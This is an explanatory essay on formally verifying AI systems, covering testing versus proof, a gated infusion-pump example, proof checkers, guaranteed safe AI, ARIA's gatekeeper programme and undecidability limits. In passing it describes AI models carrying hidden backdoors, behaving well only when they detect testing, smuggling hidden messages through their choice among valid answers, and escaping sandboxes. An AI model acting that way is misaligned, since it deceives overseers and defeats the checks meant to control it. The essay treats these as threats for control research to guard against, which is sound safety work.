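# Formal verification of advanced AI systems' specifications and behaviour, and the bootstrapping problem

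## What does it mean to prove something about an AI system?

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system meets a specification, with a program checking every step of the proof. The specification states precisely, in a formal language, what the system must or must not do. Some researchers hold that people can trust advanced AI systems only with such proofs. Others answer that the proofs cannot cover the properties that matter, or that producing them would require an AI as capable and as untrusted as the one being verified.

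### Testing and proof

People usually check whether a system works by trying it on some inputs and looking at the results, but they can try only a few inputs. In *Notes on Structured Programming*, Dijkstra (1970) gave the example of a circuit at his university that multiplied two 27-bit whole numbers. There are 2⁵⁴ possible pairs, about 18 quadrillion, and testing them all at some tens of microseconds each would take more than 10,000 years. The circuit would perform almost none of these multiplications in its working life, but its users needed every one to be right because nobody knew in advance which would come up. Dijkstra concluded that testing can be used to show the presence of bugs, "but never to show ...". His remedy was to reason from the circuit's structure instead of treating it as a black box.

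AI systems add further difficulties. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) notes that ChatGPT went through months of detailed evaluation, yet users found ways around its safety measures within a day of its release. The paper does accept that tests can support a numerical estimate. If a driverless car covers a million miles without a human stepping in, its failure rate is probably below one per million miles. But this estimate holds only while conditions stay the same, and it may no longer hold if, say, human drivers get used to such cars and drive more aggressively around them.

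A proof argues from how the system works and covers every case that the mathematics describes. A proof about a system that acts on its surroundings therefore needs a world model, which is a mathematical description of those surroundings. The proof does not cover anything the world does that the model leaves out.

### A pump with a gate

Infusion pumps, which deliver drugs into a patient's body at a set rate, illustrate the difference between testing and proof. The FDA, which regulates medical devices in the US, says that the software in a modern pump may exceed 100,000 lines, and that comprehensive system-level testing is beyond the state of the art for all but the simplest systems. It has worked with universities on an alternative, in which engineers verify a model of the pump and then prove that the software conforms to the model.

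In a hypothetical pump, much simpler than a real one, an AI reads the patient's chart and vital signs and proposes doses, but it cannot control the motor. A short program, the gate, sits between the AI and the motor. The gate keeps a running total of what it has released in the current clock hour (from 14:00 to 15:00, say) and resets it to zero when a new hour begins. If a proposed dose would bring the total to 10 units or less, the gate releases the dose and updates the total. Otherwise it refuses the dose and leaves the total unchanged.

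To state the specification formally, number the released doses 1, 2, 3 and so on. Write dᵢ for the size of dose i and hᵢ for the clock hour in which the gate released it. Let S(h, n) be the amount released in hour h, counting only the first n doses:

S(h, n) = the sum of dᵢ over all i ≤ n with hᵢ = h.

The specification is then a single line:

for every clock hour h and every n ≥ 0, S(h, n) ≤ 10.

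Testing could cover only a tiny fraction of the possible cases. If the AI can propose anything from 0.1 to 10 units in steps of 0.1, it has 100 choices each time, so there are 100²⁰, or 10⁴⁰, possible sequences of twenty proposals. The proof instead uses induction, which Dijkstra called the only pattern of reasoning he knew that could cope with loops. It shows that a claim holds at the start, and that if the claim holds after n steps, it also holds after n + 1. The claim therefore holds after any number of steps.

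Here the claim has two parts: no hour's sum exceeds 10, and the gate's stored total equals the sum for the current hour. Before the first release every sum is zero, and so is the stored total. Now suppose that both parts hold after n releases. The clock may pass into a new hour before the next one. The gate then resets its total to zero, which is correct, because no dose has yet fallen in the new hour. Refused proposals change nothing. When the gate does release dose n + 1, in hour k, it has just checked that the stored total plus dₙ₊₁ is at most 10. The stored total equals S(k, n), so

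S(k, n + 1) = S(k, n) + dₙ₊₁ ≤ 10.

The sums for all other hours don't change, and the gate stores the new total, so both parts hold after n + 1 releases, completing the proof.

The argument doesn't depend on how the AI picks its doses. Even a badly trained AI, or one trying to hurt the patient, could get no more than 10 units out of the gate in a clock hour. The argument does assume a very small world model, in which the clock never jumps back to an earlier hour, the motor delivers exactly what the gate releases, and nothing else alters the gate's memory.

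Engineers have done this for more realistic pumps. Kim, Ayoub and colleagues (2011), in *Safety-Assured Development of the GPCA Infusion Pump Software*, started from the FDA's reference model of a pump that lets patients request extra pain relief. The model has more than 50 states and 100 transitions. They translated it by hand into a form that includes timing, then used a model checker, which explores every state the model can reach, to confirm that the model obeyed rules such as "no normal extra doses while an alarm is sounding". A tool then generated code from the verified model, and the team ran it on a real pump. But they relied on testing to check the finished code against the model.

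### Finding a proof and checking one

The induction above is a proof for human readers, who fill in small gaps without noticing, whereas a formal proof has no gaps. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, defines a formal proof as one checked exhaustively down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. People write formal proofs in proof assistants such as Lean, Rocq and Isabelle, which are programs for stating theorems and checking proofs of them.

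A proof assistant is a large program, but only a small part of it, the kernel, decides whether a proof passes. Lean's reference manual describes a minimal kernel that just checks finished proofs. Much of the remaining code helps users find proofs, and a bug in that code cannot make a false theorem pass, because the kernel still has to check the resulting proof. Rocq has the same design, which its manual calls the de Bruijn criterion. Kernels have had bugs too, and in *Riemann con leche* Breitner (2026) recommends running several independent checkers for important proofs.

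Checking a proof is easy because it is mechanical. The checker goes through the steps in order and confirms that each follows from earlier steps by one of a fixed list of rules. Finding a proof is harder because the steps have to be chosen. With only ten plausible moves at each point, there are 10⁵⁰ possible sequences of fifty steps, and most lead nowhere. No method always works, either. In a passage that *godels lost letter* (2009) reproduces, Alan Turing set out to prove that no machine could determine, for every formula, whether it has a proof.

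Limiting a proof's length makes the search for it finite, but the search can still take too long to be practical. Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), by the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow, gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. A computer can check a list of 300 names by looking up 44,850 pairs, but nobody knows a way to find such a list that is much faster than trying every group. Whether all problems whose answers can be checked quickly can also be solved quickly is the P versus NP question, which was still open in December 2026. Kurt Gödel raised a version of it with John von Neumann in 1956. According to Scientific American's *Searching for Easy Answers to Hard Computational Questions*, he thought that a machine able to find proofs quickly could take over a mathematician's mental work on yes-or-no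 questions. In practice, finding proofs of limited length is vastly harder than checking them, though it is still conceivable that the gap is smaller than it looks.

AI has greatly reduced the work of finding formal proofs. By Hales's account, the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, took people some 20 work-years. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that its AI had produced a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. This was autoformalisation, in which an AI translates ordinary language or informal mathematics into a formal language.

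Checking a proof still takes far less work than finding one. On 20 November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge released an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers, as 17 million lines of Lean. Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that one independent checker checked the proof in 3 minutes 15 seconds on 64 processor threads, and another in just under 28 minutes on 80. Lean's own kernel, which uses a single thread, needs much longer. The next day, the maintainers of Lean and its main library certified the result in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026), without having to understand the proof first or trust the AI that wrote it.

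This is why proof certificates are valuable. A proof certificate is a written proof, or other object, that a simple program can check, so people don't have to trust whoever produced it. Dalrymple and colleagues put an adequate checker at a few hundred lines of human-written code. People would need to understand that code but would not have to read the proof.

A verifier is sound if it never approves a system that violates the specification, and complete if it approves every system that meets it. A verifier that rejected everything would be sound but useless. Soundness matters more for safety, because incompleteness only causes a verifier to reject some systems that meet the specification.

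Even with a sound verifier, a proof depends on a trusted base, which is everything that must be right for the proof to mean what people take it to mean. For the pump, this includes the kernel that accepted the proof, the compiler that turned the gate's code into machine instructions, the processor, the specification and the world model. seL4 is the core of an operating system, and its developers have proved its C code correct. *What the Proofs Assume* is their unusually frank list of what they take on trust. They assume that about 340 lines of hand-written low-level code for one family of processors and some 1,200 lines of start-up code are correct, and that the hardware works as the formal model predicts. They also assume that the logic is consistent and that the proof assistant checked the proof properly, but they think these assumptions are much less likely to cause trouble because "humans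 are good at creating proofs, computers are very good at checking them".

### Four things one might try to prove

"Verified AI" can mean at least four things, and a proof of one of them is not a proof of the others.

The most basic is that the specification is the right one. The doctors may not have meant 10 units per clock hour, and that limit may not protect the patient. The *Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue, Ong and colleagues, 2025), a statement of research priorities in AI safety, calls checking this "validation" and sums it up as "did I build the right system?" Verification, summed up as "did I build the system right?", takes the specification as given. The doctors' intention is not a formal object, so no theorem can compare the specification with it. At most, one can prove consequences of the specification and ask the doctors whether they accept them. Some requirements are not formalised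 at all. Kim and colleagues, for example, could not formalise the FDA's requirement that a pump have a drug library configurable by type of patient and place of care, and left it to human review of the design. The same distinction applies in mathematics, where the Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* tells users to separate whether a theorem has a valid proof from what the theorem means.

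One can also try to prove something about the neural network inside the AI. A trained network is a long calculation that turns numbers into other numbers, and the aim is to prove that it has some property for every input in a given range. For the pump, the property might be that the network never proposes more than 4 units while the patient's heart rate is below 50. The proof about the gate doesn't help here, because proving this property requires reasoning about the network's own arithmetic, which may involve millions or billions of learned numbers.

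One can also prove that a network's outputs obey a rule without proving anything about the network itself. The gate does this for actions, and the same approach works for programs. An AI can write a program together with a proof certificate, and people can refuse to run the program until a kernel has accepted the proof. Dalrymple and colleagues stress that such a guarantee can hold even if nobody can interpret the AI.

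Most people want to know whether the deployed system will behave safely in the world. For the pump, that means the patient does not come to harm, and a limit on units per hour is only a proxy for that. A proof would need a world model that relates doses to their effects in the body and covers the patient's other drugs and the nurse who changes the bag. Dalrymple and colleagues call this the step from input-output relations to input-outcome relations. Their family of proposals, guaranteed safe AI, pairs an AI with a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. Where an outright proof is out of reach, the guarantee may be a bound on the probability of harm. In 2025, the *Singapore Consensus* said that formal verification gives a 100% guarantee under its stated assumptions, but that existing methods could not yet give strong assurances about how the most advanced AI systems behave.

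### The bootstrapping problem

A competent programmer could write the pump's specification, gate and proof in an afternoon. For an AI that ran a whole hospital, somebody would have to specify what it must never do, model its environment, and find proofs that might be far too long for human mathematicians. The obvious candidate for that work is another capable AI, but then people have to rely on the work of an AI that nobody has verified, and verifying it seems to require yet another. This is the bootstrapping problem. Ashby's law of requisite variety, a principle from cybernetics, seems to make this problem worse. According to the *Singapore Consensus*, the law means that safety guarantees generally require a controller at least as complex as the system it controls. It helps that a small program can check a proof no matter who found it. But such a program can't determine whether a specification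 says what people meant or whether a world model is accurate, and an untrusted AI may have written both.

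## Why do some researchers say advanced AI cannot be trusted without proofs?

Most researchers who want proofs for advanced AI rely on some version of this argument:

1. Tests cannot show that a capable AI is safe, because it will meet situations that nobody tested and may behave differently when people are testing it.
2. A proof holds no matter who wrote it, so people can rely on a proof even if they distrust the AI that found it.
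3. AI is making proofs cheap enough to demand them for large, complicated systems.
4. Dangerous capabilities should therefore run only behind proofs.

The conclusion also depends on people being able to state formally what would count as dangerous.

### What tests miss

Dijkstra complained that testing leaves too many inputs to try. AI adds further problems, because users experiment with it and it may be able to tell when it is being tested.

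*Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), the founding plan of a research programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), described how developers usually evaluate a model before release. They give it a finite set of prompts, estimate how often its answers are unsafe, and approve it if the rate is low enough. An unsafe answer proves there is a problem, but finding none gives little confidence about prompts outside the set. Users also build programs that call a model repeatedly and feed its answers back to it, and there are even more possible programs of this kind than possible prompts.

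Dalrymple and colleagues worry more about opponents. Someone could plant a backdoor in a model, a secret trigger for bad behaviour, and make it cryptographically hard for testers to find. An AI might also detect features that occur only in tests and behave well only there. Song and colleagues report in the *Singapore Consensus* that by 2025 researchers had already seen AI systems behave differently depending on whether they inferred that a situation was real or simulated.

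Dalrymple and colleagues cite bridges as a precedent. About a quarter of those built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, but the rate fell below 0.4% per decade once engineers understood the theory better. This improvement is a good argument for theory over trial and error but a weaker one for formal proof, since engineers achieved it with calculations, measured loads and generous safety margins.

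### Proofs from an author nobody trusts

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) made the case most boldly in *Provably safe systems*. They wrote that no system, however intelligent, can prove a mathematical falsehood or do what is provably impossible. They based their plan on proof-carrying code, an idea from George Necula's 1998 thesis, in which a program comes with a proof that it meets a specification and the computer checks the proof before running the program.

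Tegmark and Omohundro would extend this to all kinds of machines. In one example, terrorists use AI to design a virus, hire a laboratory to make it and spread it with drones. Under the researchers' plan, the design software, computer chips, DNA synthesiser and drones would each work only if given a proof of safety. AI could write the code and the proofs, but never the program that checks the proofs. The finished systems would mostly be ordinary code rather than neural networks, whose workings they considered too messy to verify. Neural networks would discover useful algorithms, which AI would then rewrite as code.

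Even when a proof is valid, a hostile AI keeps some freedom, because many answers may satisfy the same specification and the AI chooses among them. The pump's gate accepts any series of doses that stays within the limit. An AI with 100 dose sizes to choose from could therefore use each dose to send about 6.6 bits of a hidden message (the base-2 logarithm of 100). Nora Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025) proposes demanding a second proof that the answer is the only correct one. The AI can then only give that answer or decline, which conveys at most one bit. For the many practical problems with more than one good answer, she would settle for a cap on how much information the choice can carry.

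In 2023 there was only modest evidence that proofs would become easy to produce. Tegmark and Omohundro pointed to AI systems that had proved 56.5% of the theorems in a standard collection in 2020 and 82.6% in 2022. They also argued that splitting proofs into shorter parts could bring further progress. If the number of candidate proofs doubles with each added symbol, finding a proof of length 2n means searching about 2²ⁿ candidates. Splitting the proof into two halves reduces this to 2ⁿ + 2ⁿ. For n = 30, that is roughly two billion candidates instead of a billion billion, provided that a person or an AI can guess a useful halfway point.

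Later events have supported this part of the argument more than any other. By November 2026, AI had written formal proofs of Fermat's Last Theorem and the Riemann hypothesis, and Lean's maintainers had certified the second. But mathematicians had stated both theorems precisely long before any AI proved them, and nobody has yet defined AI safety with comparable precision.

### What the word "only" depends on

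The subtitle of Tegmark and Omohundro's paper calls provable safety "the only path to controllable AGI" (AGI is AI that can do most of what people can do). Their argument starts from Gödel's completeness theorem, a different result from his more famous incompleteness theorems. By this theorem, if a statement in first-order logic, the standard logic of mathematics, cannot be proved from a set of axioms, then some structure satisfies the axioms but makes the statement false. Since computers have a finite number of states, Tegmark and Omohundro conclude that if a safety property has no proof, there must be a way to violate it. A sufficiently powerful AI may well find it.

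For a finite machine, we can show without using Gödel's results that there is either a proof of safety or an attack. A list of every state the machine can reach would prove it safe if none of those states were unsafe. Otherwise, the route to an unsafe state would be an attack.

Suppose the pump's programmer had made the gate update its total only after the motor stopped. The induction would then fail, because the stored total could lag behind the amount released. The step where it fails points to an attack. The AI proposes 6 units and then, while the motor is still running, another 6. The gate compares each proposal with a stored total of zero and allows both, so the patient gets 12 units. Testers who always waited for the motor to stop would never have noticed the flaw.

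However, this shows only that a proof *exists* for any finite system that is safe. The proof might be a list too long for any computer to store. Someone who has found neither a proof nor an attack can't tell a safe system from one with an undiscovered flaw. Tegmark and Omohundro accept that infrastructure could be safe even if nobody has written down the proof. They still want a written proof because an intelligent opponent could fake or manipulate every other kind of evidence.

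The word "only" therefore depends on a much stronger version of the claim in the list above that tests are not enough. It requires that no combination of testing, monitoring and inspecting a network's insides could ever justify enough confidence. The failures of testing show only that testing alone can mislead people. In their abstract, the two make the narrower claim that theirs is the only path that *guarantees* safe, controlled AGI. If a guarantee means a proof, this is true almost by definition, but it gives no reason to reject the alternatives to anyone who would accept a low estimated risk.

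A year later both men took a more cautious position in a paper on guaranteed safe AI. They and their co-authors recommend combining several methods, including ordinary testing. They also acknowledge that their framework may not be the only way to get a guarantee, since researchers might instead extract a readable set of rules from a network and prove things about those rules directly.

### The guaranteed safe AI framework

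Dalrymple and colleagues define a guaranteed safe AI system as one with a quantitative safety guarantee that comes from a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The world model should cover every future effect of the AI that is relevant to the specification and, where feasible, include too many possibilities rather than too few. The specification should encode how much risk society accepts, ideally after collective deliberation. The verifier has to show quantitatively that the AI meets the specification relative to the world model.

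The guarantee may be only an estimate of a limit on the probability of harm, rather than a proved limit. The estimate is certain to become accurate if the computer runs for long enough, but how far off it is now may be unknown.

The authors grade the possible versions of each component by how much safety they would provide if they worked.

| Grade | World model | Safety specification | Verifier |
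|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; assumptions stay implicit in the training data | None | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | A trained simulator that nobody can interpret | The intuitions of human judges | Improvised tests |
| 2 | A learned generator of cause-and-effect models, which people compare with scientists' own | Ordinary language, as an uninterpretable AI understands it | A standard set of tests |
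| 3 | Cause-and-effect models that experts have fully audited | Hand-written rules for limited properties | Randomised tests built from a template |
| 4 | Models proved to be sound simplifications of physical law | Formal logic, with neural networks supplying the meaning of some concepts | Automated search for inputs that cause failures |
| 5 | None needed; the specification covers all possible worlds | Parts that an AI wrote and people audited | The same search, guided by the AI's internal states |
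| 6 | – | Hand-written rules for comprehensive properties | A method that would cover every input if it ran for ever |
| 7 | – | Everything that people might want, in all contexts | A combination of the methods at grades 5 and 6 |
| 8 | – | – | The same, with a known limit on what it has missed so far |
| 9 | – | – | A proved upper limit on the probability of failure, which may be zero |
| 10 | – | – | The same, with a proof short enough for people to read |

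The authors think strong guarantees need a verifier at grade 8 or above. The pump's gate would score 10 for its verifier, because its proof fits on a page, but only 3 for its specification, which covers one limited property. A high grade for one component can't make up for a low grade for another. For example, a grade 9 verifier with a grade 1 world model gives a rigorous limit on how often things go wrong inside a simulator that nobody understands.

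Dalrymple and colleagues also see practical advantages of proofs. Developers have to repeat expensive tests for each new AI, but they could reuse a specification and a verification method, which would lower the cost per system. Outsiders could read the specification and object to it. Rival companies or states could check one another's certificates without trusting one another, much as inspections have made some nuclear treaties possible.

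### The gatekeeper

ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme set out to build such a system. Dalrymple, the programme's first director, called its central idea a gatekeeper and planned to build the gatekeeper largely out of AI.

Developers would begin with several copies of one leading AI model. Some, kept to roughly human ability, would help experts write the world model and the specification, and people would audit every change. Another copy, possibly far beyond human ability, would search for proofs. Developers would train a further copy to do the actual job, such as balancing an electricity grid, using training methods that made it easier to verify. They could deploy it only after a formally verified proof checker had accepted a certificate of its safety.

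Dalrymple set the standard he wanted beside the one that evaluators now use. Simplified a little, the two are:

testing: the average chance of an unsafe answer, over the questions in Q, is at most p;

gatekeeper: for every condition C in I, the chance of an unsafe outcome, given C, is at most p.

Q is a finite list of questions, and I is an infinite family of conditions that the AI might face. An average can hide a rare but disastrous question. The gatekeeper's limit must hold under each condition separately.

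His sample specification requires a probability below 1 in 10,000 that the AI harms someone who would have been unharmed if it had done nothing. For the pump, this would count a patient whom the drug injured, but not one whom the illness would have injured anyway.

Proving in advance that a neural network will always act safely may be too hard, so the plan included a way to check each action separately. It uses a simple backup controller designed only to bring the system back to safety. Before each action, the verifier must certify that the backup could very likely still do this afterwards. If the verifier can't do so, or runs out of time, the backup takes over immediately, relying on the certification made before the previous action. The argument is an induction, like the one for the gate. For the pump, the backup might be a slow fixed drip. Before each dose, the verifier would show that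 the drip could still return the patient's drug level to a safe range afterwards, which requires a model of the patient's body.

Dalrymple expected three doubts: that nobody can specify safety in the real world, that AI with proofs could not compete with AI without them, and that it would go unused in the economy even if it could compete. He organised the programme to answer them. He also hoped that successful demonstrations might lead the main players to agree to use superhuman AI only inside systems with quantitative guarantees until the world could defend itself against rogue AI. In his simplified game-theory model, such an agreement could hold if it lasted less than 15 years and the restricted AI delivered more than 5% of the value of unrestricted AI during that time.

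### ARIA changes course

The programme soon changed this plan. In ARIA's November 2025 interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, Dalrymple said that every leading model of the previous twelve months had been more capable than he had expected. ARIA had been about to choose the winner of a competition to develop the machine-learning part of the gatekeeper. He now thought that ordinary commercial models would soon have many of the necessary skills, and that the competition would probably end without a winner. ARIA cancelled the competition and moved the £18m to tooling, meaning the languages, databases and proof checkers that AI systems would use. As a first demonstration, Dalrymple favoured a formally verified firewall to protect the internet connections that power grids, water systems and air traffic control now rely on.

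ARIA later also dropped its planned second round of projects on physical systems and turned to cybersecurity. The agency explains on its *Safeguarded AI* programme page that those projects were meant to demonstrate a much less risky way of deploying AI than general chat access, but that rapid progress had disproved the hypothesis that "high-risk dual-use AI might not be made openly available". A gatekeeper restrains an AI only if the person running the AI installs one, so when anyone can download a dangerous model, it is more useful to protect the systems the model might attack.

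Ammann replaced Dalrymple as director, and Dalrymple became an adviser. In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's new thesis of May 2026, Ammann judged that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. She set a new aim of making society more resilient. Cybersecurity came first because the need was urgent and because an earlier American programme had shown that verified software could withstand skilled attackers, even on a helicopter with people aboard. The programme has a £59m budget, and ARIA is spending £22m on eight cybersecurity projects, which range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices.

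So the advocates' prediction about AI came true early, but they became less hopeful that governments and companies would act on it. Ammann also left open how much AI can help if it is poorly aligned with what people want, and whether leading models will stay "reasonably steerable through 2030". Even with a checker that rejects false proofs, a poorly aligned AI might not search hard for true ones.

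### What present methods can deliver

The *Singapore Consensus*, which came out of an April 2025 conference with more than 100 participants from 11 countries, involved many of the same people. Tegmark, Stuart Russell and Yoshua Bengio, who all co-wrote the paper on guaranteed safe AI, were on the planning committee, and Dalrymple contributed. Even so, Song and colleagues list guaranteed safety as one research direction among many, alongside monitoring, robustness testing and the study of networks' insides. They mention that formal verification might cover AI-written code, the software around a model and the measures that contain it. They judged that strong assurances about the most advanced systems themselves were still out of reach.

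Someone can accept this and still think proofs should be compulsory, but they then have to accept that, for now, the most capable systems should not run where they could be dangerous. Tegmark and Omohundro come close to saying this when they argue that people who want to be sure their AI never escapes or invents a bioweapon should never run a version that doesn't provably obey those requirements. The AI-written proofs of 2026 haven't removed the difficulty, because they are proofs about numbers, not about how a neural network will behave.

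### Can verified systems compete?

Holding back powerful AI is expensive, and companies that do it may lose to competitors. This worry is behind an objection that Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a software-testing library with about a million users, raises in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He likes formal verification and wants it used alongside other approaches, but he rejects the proposal to build verified software *instead of* generally capable AI. He doubts that conventional programs can beat learned networks at the tasks that suit learning best. He is happy for people to use verified software where it works better, but argues that they will still want machine learning for everything else, and that somebody will have to deal with the risks. He also doesn't think an AI confined to answering questions would remain just a tool, because a user could ask it for the best next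 action, have it write the answer as commands to a robot, and repeat the exchange in a loop.

Tegmark and Omohundro had already argued that verification need not reduce performance. They wrote that networks are good at *learning* because training can improve them through many small adjustments, but that once a network has found a good algorithm, ordinary code can run it just as efficiently. This assumes that someone can extract the algorithm from the network. They conceded that an AI might need human-level general intelligence to turn its own knowledge into code, and that some researchers think this would be too late.

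Tegmark (2025) was more hopeful in *Provably Safe AI*. He observed that cats can't write code, while people can write down a modest part of what they know as programs, and he conjectured that this share keeps growing with intelligence. He also reported that AI could already produce code with a proof for 27% to 82% of test specifications, depending on the programming language. The conjecture may be right, but the human example is discouraging because, as Song and colleagues point out, a physicist can typically program a way to steer a rocket but not the method they use to recognise their own mother.

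Omohundro's direct reply to the talk, in a comment under Ammann's response to critics, is stronger. He wrote that developers need not give up machine learning, because a network can compute in any way as long as it gives the gatekeeper a solution together with a proof. The pump already works much like this, except that the gate checks each dose itself instead of requiring a proof. The AI can still use all its skill in choosing doses, except when a patient really needs more than 10 units in an hour. Omohundro's answer is a good one wherever people can specify an acceptable result. It doesn't help when the same AI explains to a nurse in plain English why it recommends changing the drug, because nobody has a formal definition of good advice.

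Ammann sees much the same limits. She recommends the approach for fields with solid science and little chaos, such as electricity grids and supply chains, but does not think it is promising for chatbots. She adds that many narrow applications could together cover a wide range of uses.

Hatfield-Dodds answered that this was what frustrated him. He said advocates talk about closed, well-understood fields when they argue that the approach is feasible, but about the dangers of advanced AI in general when they argue that it is important. He called the agenda "vaporware" and said he would love to see a demonstration. Another commenter thought this unfair to a proposal less than a year old.

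ARIA planned a demonstration that would have directly tested his objection. Dalrymple wanted to show, in simulation, that a learned controller for an important complex system could have proven safety limits and also beat uncertified controllers on performance and resilience. The demonstration was part of the machine-learning work that ARIA abandoned in November 2025.

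## Do theorems of logic rule out verifying a general AI?

Hatfield-Dodds doubted that verified systems could compete with unverified ones. Other critics argue that verifying a general AI is mathematically impossible. They rely on theorems about the limits of mechanical reasoning that Kurt Gödel, Alan Turing, Boris Trakhtenbrot and Henry Rice proved between 1931 and 1953. Nobody disputes the theorems, but they limit AI verification less than the critics suppose.

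### Why no program can sort all programs into safe and unsafe

Turing showed in 1936, in slightly different terms, that no program can correctly determine, for every program, whether it will ever stop. Suppose a program D could do this. Then somebody could write a program G that runs D on G's own code, loops for ever if D predicts that G will stop, and stops if D predicts that G will loop. D would be wrong about G either way, so D cannot exist.

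The same limit applies to safety. Take any program P and build a new program Q for a pump that has no gate:

1. Q simulates P without touching the motor.
2. If P stops, Q releases 50 units of the drug.

Q is unsafe if P stops, but safe if P runs for ever, because Q then never reaches its second step. If a verifier classified every program correctly, we could tell whether P stops from its answer for Q. Since no program can determine that for every P, no such verifier exists. This kind of argument, which turns one problem into another, is called a reduction.

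Rice's theorem generalises the result to every property that depends only on what a program computes, not on how it is written. If some programs have the property and others lack it, no procedure can correctly decide, for every program, whether it has the property. The proof is almost the same. Suppose that a program which runs for ever without producing anything lacks the property (if it has the property, swap "has" and "lacks" below). Choose a program R that has it, and build a program that simulates P and then behaves like R. The new program has the property exactly when P stops. The theorem doesn't cover facts about a program's text, such as whether it has fewer than 100 lines. Kang and Kim (2026), in *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁*, note that it doesn't strictly cover escaping from a sandbox either, because escaping is something a program does while running, not part of the function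 it computes, so they use the reduction directly.

Pérez-Acle (2026) stresses in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* that the limit is one-sided. Anyone can confirm that an unsafe program is unsafe by running it until it breaks the rule, but no method can confirm the safety of every safe program. His example is a short program that goes through the even numbers from 4 upwards and does the forbidden thing if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. This program is safe exactly when Goldbach's conjecture is true. Mathematicians have found no exception below 4 × 10¹⁸, but the conjecture was still open when he wrote in November 2026.

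A more capable AI can't avoid this problem. An AI could search for inputs that would make a program misbehave, and clear the program if it finds none within some computable limit. Kang and Kim prove that such an AI will wrongly clear infinitely many unsafe programs, however well its developers trained it. If it wrongly cleared only finitely many, someone could give it a list of those exceptions, and it would then classify every program correctly, which is impossible.

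### Safe programs without proofs

Gödel's first incompleteness theorem applies to any formal system that contains basic arithmetic, has no contradictions and has axioms that a program can list. Some statements in the language of such a system can be neither proved nor disproved within it.

For safety, this means that some safe programs have no proof of safety in the system. If every safe program had one, a verifier could alternate between running the program for a while to look for a violation and checking some possible proofs for a proof of safety. One of these searches would always succeed, so the verifier would classify every program, which the reduction rules out.

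Pérez-Acle constructs such a program for any sound verifier. It searches for a certificate of its own safety that the verifier would accept, and does the forbidden thing if it finds one. A sound verifier can't accept any certificate for this program, because the program would then be unsafe. So the search never ends and the program is safe, but the verifier can never certify it. The program is only slightly longer than the verifier. When he built it for four simple verifiers, it needed fewer than 950 characters on top of the verifier's own code. Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, likewise derive limits for a verifier that may answer "don't know", and describe their proof as a restatement of Gödel's. (Löb's theorem, a relative of Gödel's, causes trouble for an AI that tries to prove its successor safe.)

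Real computers have finite memory, but Trakhtenbrot's theorem shows that this only partly avoids these limits. No program can list all the statements of first-order logic that are true in every finite structure. For any program P, one can write a formula that describes a run of P from start to stop, with one axis for time and another for memory. The formula is true in some finite structure if and only if P stops. If P never stops, the formula's negation is true in every finite structure, so a complete list of such truths would let us confirm that P runs forever.

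One can in principle check a single pump with a fixed amount of memory, but no general method can confirm every design that is safe at all finite memory sizes. Gumbau Mezquita (2026) builds on this distinction in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, while conceding that any single finite system is decidable.

The theorem also limits Tegmark and Omohundro's argument that if a safety property has no proof, there must be a way to violate it. They relied on Gödel's completeness theorem, which supplies a structure in which the property fails, but that structure may be infinite. So for a design with no fixed size, a missing proof needn't mean that anyone can attack a real machine.

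### Applying the theorems to AI

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016) gave the best-known version of the impossibility argument in *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, which a journal published in 2021. They generously assumed that people could already define harm to humans perfectly. They split containment into two functions. Harm(R, D) determines whether program R will harm people on input D, and Control(R, D) lets R run if and only if it won't. Their program HaltHarm simulates an arbitrary machine and then harms people if the machine stops. By the reduction above, Harm cannot exist, so Control can't either.

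To apply this to superintelligence, they assumed that such an AI could simulate any program and would take the state of the world as its input. They acknowledged that formal verification works for restricted classes of programs, such as those used in train scheduling, but argued that such restrictions were no use here, because an AI meant to help with epidemics or climate change would need a fully general programming language and rich information about the world.

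More recent papers extend the argument. In *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution*, Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues (2026) use Gödel's and Turing's theorems to argue that any sufficiently expressive AI will behave in undecidable and unpredictable ways.

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) reach a more hopeful conclusion in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*. They accept that no algorithm can decide for every AI whether it is aligned, meaning that its outputs always satisfy a given test. But developers can instead build an AI from components they have proved aligned, combining them only in ways that preserve the property.

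Melo and colleagues also want every AI to be guaranteed to stop. An ordinary neural network always stops, because it performs a fixed number of simple operations such as addition and multiplication. If its input is L bits long, there are 2ᴸ possible inputs, and in principle a computer could test the output for each one. Developers build an AI agent by putting the network in a loop, which removes the guarantee, but a counter that ends the loop after a set number of steps restores it. Melo and colleagues also suggest a filter that replaces any output that fails the test with a harmless one, much as the pump's gate blocks an excessive dose.

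Knowing that a program always stops is not enough to make its safety decidable. Suppose a program takes a whole number n, simulates P for n steps, and does the forbidden thing if P has stopped by then. It stops on every input, but it is safe on all of them only if P never stops. Alignment becomes decidable in the network example because the inputs also have a fixed length. They also propose making an AI's reward fall the longer it runs. This would give the AI a reason to stop, but only the counter guarantees that it will. They acknowledge that an AI that always stops may still be misaligned.

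### One program at a time

The theorems rule out a single procedure that gives the right answer for every program, but they don't rule out proving that a particular program is safe. Kang and Kim call the opposite conclusion "a misreading of what undecidability is about". Such a proof already exists for the pump's gate, even though the gate may handle proposals for ever.

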